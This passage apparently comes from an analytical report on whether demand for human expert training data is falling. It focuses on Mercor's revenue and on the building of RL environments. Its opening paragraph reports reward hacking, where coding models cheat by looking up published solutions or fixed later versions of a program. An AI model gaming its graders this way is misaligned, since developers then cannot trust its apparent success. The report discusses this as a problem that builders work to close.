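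Interviewees worried most about models that earn rewards by cheating. A coding model might search for a published solution or look up a later version of the program that contains the fix. Builders often need many attempts to close these loopholes. They also have to make tasks hard enough to be useful but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts.

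Developers can also use environments to produce synthetic data, by keeping a model's successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. People build the task and its grader, and the model writes the answers.

### Mercor's revenue and the two-to-three-year forecast

Spending on experts at Mercor has risen quickly, whereas one would expect it to level off or fall if synthetic data were about to end the need for human feedback. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported in July 2026 that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91% came from companies that develop general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

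That was 70% more than Mercor's revenue in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes the 70% as year-on-year growth, which understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. Revenue for 2025 must have been about $361 million, or an average of $181 million per half-year, so revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times that average.

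Later figures show the same trend. Mercor's annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $2 billion in June, according to a post by its chief executive, Brendan Foody, cited in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). *Mercor*, by the investment research company Sacra, estimates that annualised revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. The October figure is an outside estimate, so it deserves less weight than the figures from company documents.

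These are gross figures. Mercor pays most of its revenue, about two-thirds, to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each on average.

The deadline for the forecast that Fitzpatrick disputed falls between early 2027 and early 2028, so nobody can yet call it false. But spending at Mercor was still rising steeply less than three months before the earlier date, so developers would have to stop buying very suddenly for the forecast to come true by then.

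Other evidence covers less of the market. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money, and the sum would include software as well as experts' time. Mercor's growth could also come partly from customers who left its competitors, so it doesn't measure total spending on human data.

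### Other explanations for the spending

Spending on experts can rise while the human share of training data falls. Suppose a developer goes from 10,000 expert-built tasks and a million synthetic examples to 30,000 tasks and a billion synthetic examples. Its spending on experts might triple while the expert-built share falls from about 1% to 0.003%. Revenue shows that developers still want some human work, but it doesn't measure how much of the training depends on that work.

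Competition may account for part of the demand. Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones, although the human knowledge in them is the same. The extra money buys an advantage over other laboratories. A laboratory that isn't sure whether expert data helps may also buy it because falling behind would cost far more. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion, so even a large data contract is small by comparison.

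Developers also need people to evaluate models, and would still need some tests with trustworthy answers if all their training data were synthetic. But evaluation probably doesn't explain most purchases of environments. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for test environments by 10 or 20 to one. That is one person's impression, and Mercor's revenue also includes other kinds of work. Habit is a weaker explanation, since it might lead developers to continue an old contract but wouldn't make revenue more than triple.

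The data that developers buy as human also contains a growing amount of model output. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on inference, the cost of running AI models, as on employee salaries. Those salaries exclude payments to contractors, so Mercor still doesn't spend more on models than on people overall. But 周 describes AI systems that interview applicants and mark answers against experts' rubrics, and says that Mercor reported 89% agreement between AI and human marking on one of its tests. Contractors may use models as well. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't handing the work to a language model.

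The revenue figures are least informative about firms that want a model for their own work. Only about 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $55 million, came from customers other than model developers. Foody argues that a model lacks knowledge of both how professionals do a task and how a particular company wants it done. The laboratories' spending is mostly evidence of demand for the professional knowledge. It reveals little about what an insurer would pay people to teach a model its own rules, or whether the insurer could get the same result from its documents.

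Mercor expects this to change. According to 茄子, it has told investors that by 2028 it will earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from model developers. Jai Das, whose firm invests in Mercor, told Riley that companies will buy more expert data as freely available models become good enough to build on. Mercor and Das both have a financial interest in these forecasts. If the forecasts prove right, these customers' spending will be better evidence about domain-specific fine-tuning than the laboratories' spending is now, especially if their contracts show whether they are paying for training or only for tests.
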